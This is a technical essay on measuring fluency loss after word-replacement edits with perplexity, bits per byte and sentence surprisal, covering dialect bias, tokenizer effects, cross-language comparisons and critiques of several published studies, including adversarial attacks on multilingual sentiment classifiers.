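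The method of averaging also matters when perplexity is reported for many sentences. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard formula for a whole dataset, which divides the total surprisal of all texts by their total number of tokens before taking the exponential. Averaging the perplexities themselves lets a few odd sentences dominate the result. For example, two sentences of equal length with perplexities of 20 and 2,000 have a mean perplexity of 1,010, but the standard formula gives 200.

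### Paired ratios for English dialects

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) is a good example of a paired design. Each model scored the same texts in Standard American English and in other dialects. Elle took the median ratio of the two scores for each model, then the median across 23 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, which limits the influence of unusual sentences and models. Elle also reported the share of pairs in which the version in the other dialect was harder to predict.

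Elle also scored machine translations and randomly damaged texts, so that readers can compare the dialect ratios with the ratios for other changes. The table shows some results for two datasets. In one, software applied grammatical rules to turn standard English into five dialects. The other consists of real tweets in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) that people rewrote in standard English.

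| Version compared with standard English | Ratio, rule-based texts | Harder to predict | Ratio, tweets | Harder to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of characters deleted | 12.53 | 100% | 9.64 | 100% |
| Singaporean English | 4.92 | 100% | – | – |
| Indian English | 3.99 | 100% | – | – |
| 5% of characters deleted | 3.52 | 100% | 3.06 | 98% |
| AAVE | 3.13 | 100% | 2.89 | 92% |
| 5% of characters replaced at random | 3.08 | 100% | 2.33 | 94% |
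| Appalachian English | 2.10 | 100% | – | – |
| Chicano English | 1.46 | 100% | – | – |
| Alternating capitals | 0.73 | 37% | 0.38 | 14% |
| Khmer translation | 0.24 | 15% | 0.05 | 11% |

None of these changes is a token replacement, but the same design could be used to test one. A tester could score each sentence with the replacement word, with a deliberate grammatical error, and with a correct but rare synonym chosen by a speaker. A perplexity ratio of 1.35 would then be easier to interpret, because the tester could compare it with the ratios for the error and the synonym in the same sentences.

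A tester who concludes from higher perplexity that an edit made a text less fluent must assume that fluent text is probable, that the scoring model's probabilities match speakers' judgments, that averaging over tokens still ranks the two texts correctly by fluency, and that the rise comes from unnatural wording rather than a rare but correct word.

### Is fluent text probable?

The best argument for this assumption comes from Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*. They treat the probability of a sentence as the result of two things: how likely people are to express its message, and whether they follow the grammar when they do. For a sentence s, a message m, and g = 1 if the writer follows the grammar and 0 otherwise,

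P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m),

where the sum runs over all messages and both values of g. If two sentences express the same message and one contains a single error, P(m) cancels out when one divides their probabilities. The ungrammatical sentence is then less probable by a factor of about ε/K, where ε is the chance of an error and K is the number of errors a writer could make at that point. With an error rate of 1% and 100 possible errors (invented figures), the factor is 1 in 10,000, or 9.2 nats.

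*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found that grammatical sentences were, on average, more probable than their ungrammatical counterparts in every model it examined.

The argument fails when the sentences being compared express different messages. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge", presumably because people usually write about one moon. Chomsky's 1957 sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, but almost nobody would have wanted to express its message.

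Hu and colleagues tested their theory on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As they predicted, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, and probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences were not paired. Other linguists had argued that if a model has really learned grammar, a single probability threshold should separate the two groups. Hu and colleagues reply that such a threshold is unlikely to work because a model's probabilities should also reflect what people tend to talk about.

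This is a good reason to prefer ratios to fixed thresholds, but a sentence and its synonym-replaced version are not a perfect pair either. Hu and colleagues count wording as part of the message, so for them "The hospital bought new beds" and "The infirmary bought new beds" express different messages. Part of the change in surprisal will therefore reflect how often people write "infirmary".

### Does the scoring model agree with speakers?

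Hu and colleagues also found that, within closely matched pairs, the difference in the log-probabilities models gave the two sentences correlated with the difference in how acceptable people found them. They expect this correlation to weaken as the two sentences differ more in meaning, which is a concern for edits that replace "people" with "tourists".

For dialect text, a model's perplexity can differ greatly from a speaker's judgment of fluency. In Elle's data, the median AAVE tweet had 2.89 times the perplexity of its standard version, about the same ratio as for text with 5% of its characters missing. Many AAVE speakers would presumably find the original tweet natural. The rule-based results are weaker evidence, since the software may have produced dialect sentences that no speaker would use. Some of the tweets' higher perplexity may also come from informal spelling rather than dialect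 grammar.

Using several scoring models does not solve this problem if they learned from similar text. On a set of reasoning questions in both varieties, all nine base models that Elle tested gave the AAVE version a higher surprisal, by 0.47 to 0.66 nats per token, which makes its perplexity 1.6 to 1.9 times as high. Averaging the nine models' scores would therefore still wrongly rate the AAVE version as less fluent.

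Perplexity may also be misleading when a masked language model suggested the edits, as in BAE. A scoring model with similar training will probably assign high probability to the suggested words even if a speaker objects to them, so the score partly measures how similar the two models are.

### Does averaging keep the order?

If both versions of a sentence have the same number of tokens, perplexity rises exactly when the sentence becomes less probable. This condition probably holds for most replacements of one common English word by another. Averaging over tokens is useful for comparing texts of different lengths.

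The order can change when the number of tokens does, as in the worked example. Elle's alternating capitals ("nEw BeDs") are a more extreme case. They are no more fluent than ordinary spelling, but the median perplexity on the rule-based texts was 0.73 times as high, probably because the tokenizer breaks the unusual spelling into many small pieces, most of which are easy to guess. A ratio of 0.73 means 0.31 nats less per token. If the 20-token sentence in the example became 40 tokens, its average would fall from 3.00 to 2.69 nats, but its total surprisal would rise from 60 to about 107.

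The simplest remedy is to compare sentence surprisal directly. The two versions share all their other words, so there is little need to correct for length. Biderman and colleagues describe three measures that depend less on the tokenizer, which divide by words or bytes instead of tokens. One of them is bits per byte:

bits per byte = (number of tokens / number of bytes) × log₂ PPL

Suppose the original sentence in the example has 100 bytes and the edited one has 105. Bits per byte then rise from 0.87 to 0.91, whether the new word is one token or four. Longer words still get a small advantage because they add more bytes.

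### Does a rise mean bad language?

Serious damage to a text raises its perplexity. When Elle deleted 15% of the characters, the damaged version had higher perplexity than the original in every pair. A large rise after a small edit is therefore a reasonable warning sign that the edit damaged the text.

Perplexity can also rise when the replacement word is correct. In an example by Hu and colleagues, replacing "He" with "Cordelia" in "He went to the store herself" corrects the grammar. The new sentence may still be less probable, because "he" is a far more common word than "Cordelia". A tester who relied on perplexity would then record the correction as a loss of fluency.

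Two replacements in the hospital sentence show the same problem. Suppose that "hospital" and "bought" each have a probability of 0.02 in their places, and that their replacements, "infirmary" and the ungrammatical "purchase", each have a probability of 0.00005. Each replacement adds about 6 nats, although only "purchase" is an error.

A word's overall frequency can help show whether a model finds it improbable because it is rare or because it fits the context poorly. Biderman and colleagues describe a correction of this kind for multiple-choice answers, which subtracts an answer's log-probability without the question from its log-probability after the question. The same correction can be applied to a replaced word.

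| Replacement | Surprisal in the sentence | Surprisal without context | Effect of the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| hospital → infirmary | 9.9 nats | 13.0 nats | 3.1 nats easier to predict |
| bought → purchase | 9.9 nats | 9.0 nats | 0.9 nats harder to predict |

"Infirmary" fits even though it is rarer than "purchase", which does not fit. The correction does not account for any effect on later words, and it is still subject to the scoring model's other weaknesses, including difficulty with dialects.

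### Fluency thresholds in five languages

*A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, January 2024) used a fluency threshold to decide which attacks counted as successful. It is useful here because it applied the same filter to several languages, though its models are older than the paper.

The researchers attacked DistilBERT, a small multilingual classifier that they had fine-tuned on two sentiment datasets. One contained Amazon reviews in English, German, French and Spanish, and the other contained tweets in those languages and Arabic. They left out texts longer than 32 tokens.

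Roth and colleagues compared three attacks. Two of them, mBAE and mCLARE, are multilingual versions of similar English methods, BAE and CLARE, and use multilingual BERT to suggest new words. The researchers removed the rules about stop words and parts of speech because these depend on the language. mBAE only replaces tokens, while mCLARE can also insert and merge them. Roth and colleagues' own attack trains the generative model mT5 to mislead the classifier by paraphrasing whole sentences rather than replacing tokens.

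An attack counted as a "validated success" only if it changed the prediction and the new text passed three checks:

| Check | How Roth and colleagues measured it | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Similar meaning | BERTScore, a comparison of the two texts using multilingual BERT | 0.6 |
| Same language | Confidence of a language detector | 0.5 |
| Fluency | BARTScore, the likelihood of the text under a multilingual version of the model BART | −9 (strict) or −11 (loose) |

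BARTScore is usually the average log-probability per token, which is roughly the negative logarithm of perplexity. If that definition applies here, the strict threshold allows a perplexity of up to about 8,100 and the loose one up to about 60,000. These limits are less generous than they look, because the scoring model also gave low scores to ordinary, correct sentences. For example, "I doubt that it keeps the wine cold" scored −7.60, a perplexity of about 2,000.

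With few attempts per text, the paraphrasing attack had the highest validated success rate. In many cases, the word-level attacks caught up when they could query the classifier at least 512 times. Results were fairly similar across languages, except that mBAE and mCLARE did worse in German and all three attacks did badly in Arabic.

Roth and colleagues attribute part of the German result to text length. The German test texts were shorter, so one odd word had a larger effect on the fluency score. For example, if an edit adds a total of 6 nats of surprisal to a text that averages 8.5 nats per token, the average rises to 8.8 in a 20-token text, which passes the strict threshold, but to 9.25 in an 8-token text, which fails. The lower success rates are therefore poor evidence that the classifier was more robust in German.

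The researchers suggest several reasons for the Arabic results. Arabic has rich inflection and a different structure from the other four languages. Multilingual BERT was trained on less Arabic text, is known to perform worse than models trained only on Arabic, and splits Arabic words inefficiently. The paraphrasing model was also trained on only about 6,500 Arabic examples, compared with 85,000 to 158,000 for each of the other languages.

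These reasons all concern the quality of the attacks, but the fluency check may also have contributed. A scoring model with weak Arabic could rate good Arabic sentences as disfluent, and the check would then reject them. A validated success rate counts an attack as a failure whether it failed to mislead the classifier or misled it but failed a check. The Arabic test set was also small, with about 200 tweets.

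Some of the published examples passed the checks although they should not have.

| Language | Attack | Change | Fluency | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | mCLARE | "I love" → "I not love" | −7.11 | 0.96 |
| English | mBAE | "I love" → "I doubt" | −7.60 | 0.92 |
| French | mBAE | "à peine mieux" → "vraiment bon mieux" | −4.89 | 0.99 |
| French | mCLARE | "Décevant" → "Ravel" | −5.24 | 0.97 |
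| French | Paraphrase | Whole sentence rewritten | −6.74 | 0.75 |
| German | mBAE and mCLARE | ":D" → ":Roman" | −8.19 | 0.99 |

The original French review described a new battery as "barely better" than the old one. mBAE changed this to the ungrammatical "vraiment bon mieux", roughly "really good better". This edit still got the best fluency score of the three French edits, well ahead of the grammatical paraphrase. In English, the ungrammatical "I not love" scored better than the grammatical "I doubt". Even the meaningless ":Roman", which replaced a smiley, passed the strict threshold.

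BARTScore normally measures how likely one text is given another, which may be part of the explanation. If Roth and colleagues supplied the original text, an edit that repeats most of it would score higher because of the repetition. That would favor the French word replacements, but this explanation does not fit the German example, where the paraphrase scored better (−6.58).

The similarity check also missed some changes in meaning. The French paraphrase drops the word "disappointing" and calls the new battery much better than the old one, so the classifier was right to change its answer to "positive". It was also right to label "I doubt that it keeps the wine cold" as negative. Both cases still count as successful attacks.

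### Lower perplexity after editing neurons

Nie and colleagues also used perplexity to check fluency in their work on models that answer in the wrong language. They replaced tokens in the output and edited neurons inside the model. Their results show how perplexity behaves when a model's output changes, but they do not measure robustness to token replacement because the words in the input stayed the same.

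The researchers looked for neurons that contributed to Llama3-8B's switches into English but mattered much less in the multilingually trained version of the model. They set the output of 100 such neurons to zero. They then measured the perplexity of the model's replies with XGLM-564M, a small multilingual model, and tested the edited model's accuracy on XNLI.

Average perplexity fell from 25.8 to 21.8, while average XNLI accuracy fell from 46.4% to 44.9%. The table gives the results by language. A dash means Nie and colleagues report no value.

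| Language | Lines in the right language, before → after | Perplexity, before → after | XNLI accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 33% → 85% | 30.1 → 24.7 | 42% → 37% |
| Chinese | 24% → 89% | 33.1 → 26.0 | 51% → 46% |
| French | 63% → 83% | 21.2 → 21.1 | 49% → 50% |
| German | 23% → 81% | 23.8 → 18.5 | 54% → 54% |
| Hindi | 16% → 83% | 28.5 → 22.9 | 47% → 48% |
| Italian | 40% → 95% | 25.7 → 20.2 | – |
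| Portuguese | 74% → 97% | 25.7 → 23.3 | – |
| Russian | 28% → 89% | 23.7 → 19.5 | 37% → 30% |
| Spanish | 77% → 92% | 25.4 → 23.2 | 46% → 50% |
| Turkish | 38% → 57% | 21.2 → 18.8 | 46% → 52% |
| Vietnamese | 15% → 67% | – | 46% → 37% |

Nie and colleagues conclude that the editing does not harm fluency or general ability. The perplexity figures only weakly support the claim about fluency, because the replies before and after the edit were often in different languages. Before the edit, only 24% of the lines in the Chinese test were in Chinese, and most of the model's wrong-language text was English. The perplexity figures of 33.1 before the edit and 26.0 after it therefore largely compare English text with Chinese text, and do not show that the model's Chinese improved.

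The other languages fit this explanation. Across the ten languages with perplexity values, the gain in lines in the right language correlates with the fall in perplexity at about 0.9. French, where most lines were already in the right language, hardly changed. A fairer check would have compared only replies that were in the right language both times, and had speakers of each language read some of them.

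Perplexity fell in all ten languages, but accuracy rose in four, fell in four and stayed the same in German. Perplexity fell most in Chinese, where accuracy dropped 5 points, and much less in Turkish, where accuracy rose 6 points. A model's replies can therefore become more predictable without the model getting better at a task.

The average perplexity and average accuracy also cover different languages. For the eight languages with both figures, perplexity fell from 25.9 to 21.8, while accuracy fell only from 46.5% to 45.9%. Most of the published drop in average accuracy comes from Vietnamese, which lost 9 points and has no perplexity value.

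## Comparing fluency loss between languages

In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used perplexity to judge the fluency of texts in six languages. By this measure, the Hindi texts in XNLI were the most fluent and the English ones the least. This ranking is hard to believe, because the Hindi texts are translations of the English ones, and a translation seldom reads better than its original.

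Wang and colleagues compared languages only as part of a study of how well language models write counterfactuals, which are slightly edited texts that make a classifier change its answer. They used Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-27B and Llama3.3-70B, which date from 2024 and 2025. They instructed each model in English to find the words that decided a fine-tuned mBERT classifier's answer and replace them with words that pointed to a different label. They then computed perplexity with another model, mGPT. The table gives the average perplexity of the original texts and the range of averages across the three editing models.

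| Language | XNLI, original | XNLI, edited | SIB-200, original | SIB-200, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 104.3 | 36.7–39.5 | 45.1 | 46.3–53.7 |
| Arabic | 78.3 | 36.3–37.9 | 51.5 | 77.3–124.4 |
| German | 82.0 | 32.9–33.7 | 33.6 | 31.6–34.9 |
| Spanish | 88.0 | 30.4–31.2 | 35.4 | 27.0–30.7 |
| Hindi | 66.9 | 8.1–11.3 | 42.2 | 4.4–4.8 |
| Swahili | 82.8 | 22.7–24.0 | 38.4 | 14.4–22.6 |

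The ranking of languages by perplexity depends on the dataset and on whether the texts have been edited. For the original texts, Hindi has the lowest perplexity on XNLI but only the fourth lowest on SIB-200, where German has the lowest. For the edited texts, Hindi has the lowest perplexity on both datasets by a wide margin, which Wang and colleagues interpret as superior fluency.

Each of these figures measures a level of fluency, so it does not show how much worse an edit made a text. Saying that one language "lost more fluency" than another may also mean either that speakers would reject more of its edited sentences or that its sentences got worse by more on average. If one edit in ten produces gibberish and the other nine are perfect, speakers will reject few sentences, but the average loss may still be large. Measures based on surprisal are better suited to comparing average loss.

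### The same edit in 20 tokens and in 60

In the previous section's example, an edit raised the surprisal of a 20-token sentence from 60 to 66 nats. Suppose a translation of the sentence has the same original surprisal and an edit also adds 6 nats, but the tokenizer splits the translation into 60 tokens, much as DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer might do in Marathi.

| | 20 tokens | 60 tokens |
|---|---|---|
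| Average surprisal before → after | 3.0 → 3.3 nats | 1.0 → 1.1 nats |
| Perplexity before → after | 20.1 → 27.1 | 2.7 → 3.0 |
| Rise in perplexity | 35% | 10.5% |

The 60-token sentence seems far more fluent to begin with and seems to lose less. Both impressions come from dividing by the number of tokens. If an edit adds ΔS nats and leaves the token count n unchanged, the perplexity ratio from the previous section simplifies to

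PPL(edited) / PPL(original) = exp(ΔS / n).

To raise the perplexity of the 60-token sentence by 35%, an edit must add 18 nats to its negative log-probability, which makes the sentence about 66 million times less probable. A tester who rejects every edit that raises perplexity by more than 20% would discard the edit in the 20-token sentence but keep the equivalent edit in its 60-token translation. This filter therefore accepts rougher edits in languages that need more tokens for the same sentence.

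*Apples to Apples?* (2026) reports results for GPT-2, which was trained mainly on English, on FLORES-200 sentences in four languages. The token counts in the table are the published sentence surprisal divided by the published average surprisal per token. The fifth column applies the formula to an edit that adds 6 nats. The last column shows how often GPT-2 gave the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability, where chance is 50%.

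| Language | Perplexity | Sentence surprisal (nats) | Tokens per sentence | Rise from 6 extra nats | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.8 | 99 | 25 | 27% | 97% |
| Chinese | 32.8 | 278 | 80 | 8% | 54% |
| Arabic | 12.2 | 251 | 100 | 6% | 50% |
| Russian | 9.5 | 249 | 110 | 6% | 43% |

GPT-2 scores best on Russian when measured by perplexity, even though Russian was its worst language on the grammar test. Its tokenizer breaks Russian words into pieces as small as single bytes. A Russian letter takes two bytes, and the first is nearly always one of the same two values, so a model can guess many of these pieces without knowing any Russian, which lowers its perplexity. When measured by sentence surprisal, GPT-2 does far better in English than in the other languages, as one would expect.

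The low perplexity of the edited Hindi texts may have a similar cause. If mGPT's tokenizer splits Devanagari into many easily predicted pieces, the average perplexity per token will be low however well the sentence reads.

### Characters, bytes and whole sentences

The previous section introduced bits per byte, which avoids this problem by dividing by bytes instead of tokens. Bits per character does the same with characters. For a text with surprisal S in nats and c characters,

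bits per character = S / (c × ln 2),

where ln 2 converts nats into bits. The tokenizer does not affect the number of characters or bytes, so splitting a word into more pieces no longer lowers the score by itself. Sentence surprisal is simply S, with no division at all.

The next table applies these measures to three invented translations of one sentence. The edit raises the surprisal of each translation from 60 to 66 nats and leaves all the lengths unchanged. The Hindi sentence has 80 Devanagari characters of three bytes each and 20 spaces and punctuation marks of one byte each.

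| | English | Hindi | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 20 | 60 | 25 |
| Characters | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| Bytes | 100 | 260 | 90 |
| Perplexity | 20.1 → 27.1 | 2.7 → 3.0 | 11.0 → 14.0 |
| Bits per character | 0.87 → 0.95 | 0.87 → 0.95 | 2.89 → 3.17 |
| Bits per byte | 0.87 → 0.95 | 0.33 → 0.37 | 0.96 → 1.06 |
| Sentence surprisal | 60 → 66 | 60 → 66 | 60 → 66 |

Measured in bits per character, the English and Hindi losses are about equal here, but the Chinese loss looks more than three times as large because Chinese expresses the same content in fewer characters. Measured in bits per byte, the Chinese loss is close to the English one, but the Hindi loss looks less than half as large as the English one. Hindi needs so many bytes because what a reader sees as a single written unit may be a consonant with several added signs, each of which takes three bytes (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026,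 *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*).

Reporting percentage changes removes most of this distortion. Bits per character and bits per byte both rise by 10% in all three languages, because dividing the score after the edit by the score before it cancels out the length. The length does not cancel out in a ratio of perplexities, because perplexity is the exponential of the average loss.

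Expressing fluency loss as a percentage creates a different problem when the scoring model predicts some languages better than others. With GPT-2's figures, 6 extra nats would be 6% of the surprisal for an average English sentence but only 2.4% for an average Russian one. The Russian loss would look smaller because the model predicted Russian poorly even before the edit.

Sentence surprisal avoids both divisions, but it is only comparable between texts with the same content, since longer texts nearly always have a higher total. Even faithful translations differ in length. In *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) also tried dividing the surprisal of every translation by the length of the English sentence, which doesn't change the order of the languages for a given set of texts. French stood out as the hardest language because its translations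 were long, although its average surprisal per token was lower than that of English.

Languages also differ in what they require speakers to specify. English speakers must usually show whether they mean one thing or several, and speakers of some other languages must show how they know what they are saying. Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, compared languages by the total surprisal of each sentence and relied on translators not to add or remove information. In their view, a higher total means either that the sentence contains more information or that the model predicts the language less well, and the total alone is not enough to tell which.

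### Fifty models and ten languages

*Apples to Apples?* tests how much each measure depends on the length of the text. The researchers used 50 small GPT-2-type models, each trained on one of ten languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, Finnish, French, German, Korean, Polish, Russian and Turkish. Each language had five models, with vocabularies from about 8,000 to 82,000 tokens. All the models learned from translations of the same material, mostly film and television subtitles, which came to about 20 million words in English.

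The researchers then scored FLORES-200 sentences and compared the rankings with three measures of length. A rank correlation of −1 means that longer texts always have lower scores.

| Measure | Length | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Tokens | −0.93 |
| Bits per character | Characters | −0.81 |
| Bits per byte | Bytes | −0.94 |
| Sentence surprisal | Tokens | −0.19 |
| Sentence surprisal | Characters | −0.38 |
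| Sentence surprisal | Bytes | 0.14 |

None of the three correlations for sentence surprisal is statistically significant. The other measures were unlikely to do better, because they divide total surprisal by text length. If ten translations have roughly equal totals, the longest will get the lowest score.

The figure of −0.93 reflects vocabulary size as well as differences between languages. In every language, models with smaller vocabularies needed more tokens and had lower perplexity, and this pattern had the largest effect on the ranking. The evidence for sentence surprisal is also weaker for characters and bytes than for tokens, because the researchers averaged over the five vocabularies, which left only ten data points. With so few, a result of −0.38 is compatible with a true correlation of about −0.8.

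In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether the ranking depends on the translator, using English news sentences with two independent German translations. They also built two artificial German sets, one from the lower-scoring translation of each sentence and one from the higher-scoring translation. English had a lower sentence surprisal than all four German sets. Bits per character and bits per byte also ranked the languages consistently, but with German ahead of English. With perplexity, the ranking changed depending on the translation, especially for vocabularies of about 33,000 tokens or more.

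The number of sentences mattered too. In repeated random samples of up to 100 sentences, the ranking was unstable. It settled at around 500.

The researchers then scored FLORES-200 sentences in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian with nine multilingual models. BLOOM, a 2022 model, is the most informative because its training data is well documented. It was trained on 31.3% English, 18.3% Chinese, under 1% Arabic and no Russian. Russian nevertheless ranked first by perplexity, and Chinese ranked last by bits per byte and bits per character. Only sentence surprisal ranked the languages in order of their share of the training data. This check assumes that a model is better at languages it was trained on more, which is plausible for such large differences. For models whose makers had not published the full training mix, the researchers checked only whether the main training language ranked first.

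### Objections to comparing languages at all

Poelman and de Lhoneux doubt that any of the usual measures is generally comparable between languages. They argue that translations share a meaning, but a language model assigns probabilities to specific wordings, and the same meaning can be worded in many ways.

Researchers tested whether the choice of translation affects which language looks easier, using small models trained on European Parliament proceedings. Each of about 2,000 English news sentences had four German versions: two independent translations and a heavily reworded paraphrase of each. They called a sentence inconsistent if its English score fell between the German scores, because the choice of German version would then decide which language looked easier. Between 47% and 52% of the sentences were inconsistent, depending on the measure and the model.

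Averages were steadier than comparisons of single sentences. With the single-language models, English had an average surprisal of 6.91 nats per token, and the four German sets ranged from 6.43 to 6.64. Poelman and de Lhoneux had to sort the German versions of each sentence by predictability to reverse this order. The most predictable versions averaged 5.89 nats, and the least predictable averaged 7.23. A tester would not assemble either set by accident, so the reversal is a weaker objection to comparing large averages than to comparing single sentences.

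*Apples to Apples?* responds that paraphrases do not have exactly the same meaning. "Do you know how to play chess?" asks whether someone knows the rules, while "Can you play chess?" may also ask whether there is a board. The researchers therefore left the reworded versions out of their test, though they concede that including them might have changed the result.

Neither study tests how paraphrasing affects sentence totals. Poelman and de Lhoneux ran their paraphrase test on per-token averages, bits per character and a rank-based measure, while *Apples to Apples?* covers sentence totals but no paraphrases. This gap matters for token replacement because replacing a word with a near-synonym produces a small paraphrase.

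Shani and colleagues make a different recommendation in their survey of earlier work, favouring measures based on characters, bytes or morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words) over perplexity. *Apples to Apples?* cites this advice as misleading. The two papers are closer than that suggests, since Shani and colleagues also warn that differences in bytes per character distort comparisons even after dividing by bytes. Their advice is sound for a tester who has no parallel text and would otherwise use perplexity. With parallel text, sentence surprisal removes the distortion from bytes per character.

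*Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that bits per byte still depends on the tokenizer. A model that has learned nothing and gives every token in a vocabulary of size V the same probability, 1/V, has a loss of ln V nats per token. A larger vocabulary splits a text into fewer tokens but raises the loss on each, and the two effects do not cancel. For this model, bits per byte was lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens for English text, 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian. For Chinese, it was still falling at 1.05 million.

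The same result applies to sentence surprisal. The number of bytes in a given text is fixed, so the vocabulary with the lowest bits per byte also has the lowest total surprisal. A shared tokenizer does not solve this, because one vocabulary size cannot suit English, Hindi and Russian equally well. *Apples to Apples?* classifies sentence surprisal as suitable for comparing both tokenizers and languages, but this overstates its suitability for models that have learned little of a language.

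### From levels to losses

All these experiments compare scores for unedited text. A tester who replaces words wants to know how far the score moves. For a left-to-right model, the change in sentence surprisal is

ΔS = s(new word) − s(old word) + the change in surprisal of all later words,

where a word's surprisal is the sum over its tokens.

The argument against dividing by length applies fully to comparisons between languages, because it is arithmetic. An edit that adds 6 nats does so whether the rest of the sentence has 20 tokens or 60. The correlation of −0.19 does not apply in the same way, because it shows that the totals are not closely tied to token counts but does not show whether the changes are. A rare replacement word may well have more tokens in one language than in another, and the fluency loss it causes may depend on that.

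Comparing each edited sentence with its own original answers much of the objection from paraphrases, because the rest of the wording stays the same and most of the variation it causes cancels out. The most and least predictable German versions differed by 1.34 nats per token, or about 27 nats in a 20-token sentence, which is more than four times the 6 nats in the example. If a tester compared edited German sentences with edited English ones instead, differences in wording could easily hide the effect of an edit.

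Even when the sentences are parallel, the choice of replacement word can skew a comparison between languages. Suppose a tester replaces "hospital" with "infirmary" in English and its German equivalent with the more common "Klinik". The English loss will probably be larger, but only because "infirmary" is the rarer word. To match the edits, speakers of both languages would have to replace the same word with substitutes that are about equally common and equally natural in the sentence. Using several substitutes per sentence would reduce the influence of any single choice.

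The threshold of 500 sentences may not apply either. Changes within pairs vary less than totals between sentences, which would allow a smaller sample. But a difference of a few nats between two languages is harder to detect than a difference between whole sentences. A tester can determine how many sentences are needed by drawing repeated samples of edited pairs, as *Apples to Apples?* does with unedited sentences.

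A harder problem is how the loss depends on the scoring model's general ability in a language. Mielke and colleagues describe the surprisal of sentence i in language j as

yᵢⱼ = nᵢ × exp(dⱼ) × exp(εᵢⱼ).

Here nᵢ is the amount of information in the sentence, dⱼ is the difficulty of the language under its model, and εᵢⱼ is chance variation. Difficulty multiplies the surprisal in this equation. If it also multiplies the surprisal added by an edit, an edit that raises a sentence from 60 to 66 nats in English would raise it from 90 to 99 in a language 1.5 times as hard. The losses would be 6 and 9 nats, but both would be 10%. If the harder language instead adds a fixed amount to every sentence, the same edit would raise the sentence from 90 to 96 nats. Both losses would then be 6 nats, but the percentages would differ.

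Mielke and colleagues fitted their equation to whole, unedited sentences using outdated recurrent networks, so their results do not show which assumption holds for edits. Unless absolute and percentage losses put the languages in the same order, the ranking depends on an untested assumption.

Very weak models follow neither pattern. For a model that has learned nothing, ΔS is k × ln V, where k is the number of tokens the edit adds and V is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 100,000, each added token adds 11.5 nats to ΔS. A perfect synonym and a nonsense word would get the same score if they had the same number of tokens. The closer a scoring model is to this state in a given language, the more its "fluency loss" in that language measures the length of the new words.

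The yardstick suggested in the previous section, a deliberate grammatical mistake in each original sentence, would help with both problems if speakers find the mistakes equally bad in both languages. Dividing the loss added by the replacement by the loss added by the mistake puts the languages on a common scale. If the replacement adds 6 nats in English and the mistake adds 9, the ratio is two thirds. In the harder language, they would add 9 and 13.5 nats if difficulty multiplies all losses by 1.5, or 6 and 9 nats if it adds the same amount to every version of a sentence, so the ratio is still two thirds. The tester also learns not to use the scoring model in any language where it does not assign a higher loss to mistakes than to good synonyms.

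Low bits per byte on ordinary text is no substitute for testing whether a model can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared 85 versions of an English model that differed in their tokenizers, and found almost no correlation (0.02) between bits per byte on grammatical sentences and how well the models made this distinction.

### Which languages lost most in published tests

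The figures from Wang and colleagues allow a comparison of perplexity before and after editing, although the researchers did not present them that way. The table shows the average perplexity of the edited SIB-200 texts divided by that of the originals. A ratio above 1 would normally suggest a loss of fluency.

| Language | Edited by Qwen2.5-7B | Edited by Gemma3-27B | Edited by Llama3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
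| Arabic | 2.41 | 1.59 | 1.50 |
| English | 1.03 | 1.19 | 1.17 |
| German | 1.02 | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| Spanish | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Swahili | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Hindi | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The results for Arabic and Hindi, the two extremes, are unreliable. As measured, Arabic lost the most fluency and English the second most, while Hindi became about ten times as predictable.

The SIB-200 texts treated as Arabic may be in another language. The one example of them that Wang and colleagues print appears to be Acehnese, an Indonesian language, in Arabic script, and SIB-200 includes such a version. The classifier's results fit this explanation. It got only 38% of these original texts right, compared with 70% to 88% in the other five languages, even though on XNLI it did better in Arabic than in Hindi or Swahili. With all three editing models, the edited texts were also less similar to the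 originals in "Arabic" than in any other language. If the originals were Acehnese and the models wrote partly in Arabic, as their instructions required, the ratio compares texts in two different languages.

The Hindi result is implausibly large. If the averages came from a single 60-token sentence edited by Qwen2.5-7B, its surprisal would fall from roughly 225 to 95 nats, so replacing a few words would have removed more than half the surprisal of the whole text. The problem is probably the figure for the original texts. Wang and colleagues also had the models translate edited English texts into Hindi, and those translations had perplexities between 4.0 and 9.4. Such values seem normal for Hindi under mGPT, so the averages of 42.2 for the original SIB-200 texts and 66.9 for XNLI look odd. A few extreme sentences could have raised those averages, or the software may have computed them differently.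 Either explanation would also cast doubt on the ratios for the other languages.

On XNLI, perplexity fell in every language, to between 12% and 48% of its original value. These figures are also unreliable, because the models edited only the first sentence of each pair, while the original averages cover both sentences. The second sentences are often short, and short texts tend to have higher perplexity because the model scoring them has little context.

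English, German and Spanish show no obvious errors of this kind on SIB-200. English has the highest ratio of the three with every editing model, but this is weak evidence that it lost the most fluency. The edits were meant to change the topic, for example from sport to travel, and a new topic can be easier or harder to predict than the old one. The replacements could also differ between languages, and the models returned the SIB-200 text unchanged in 6.7% of cases on average. German and Spanish may also need more tokens than English, which would lower their ratios.

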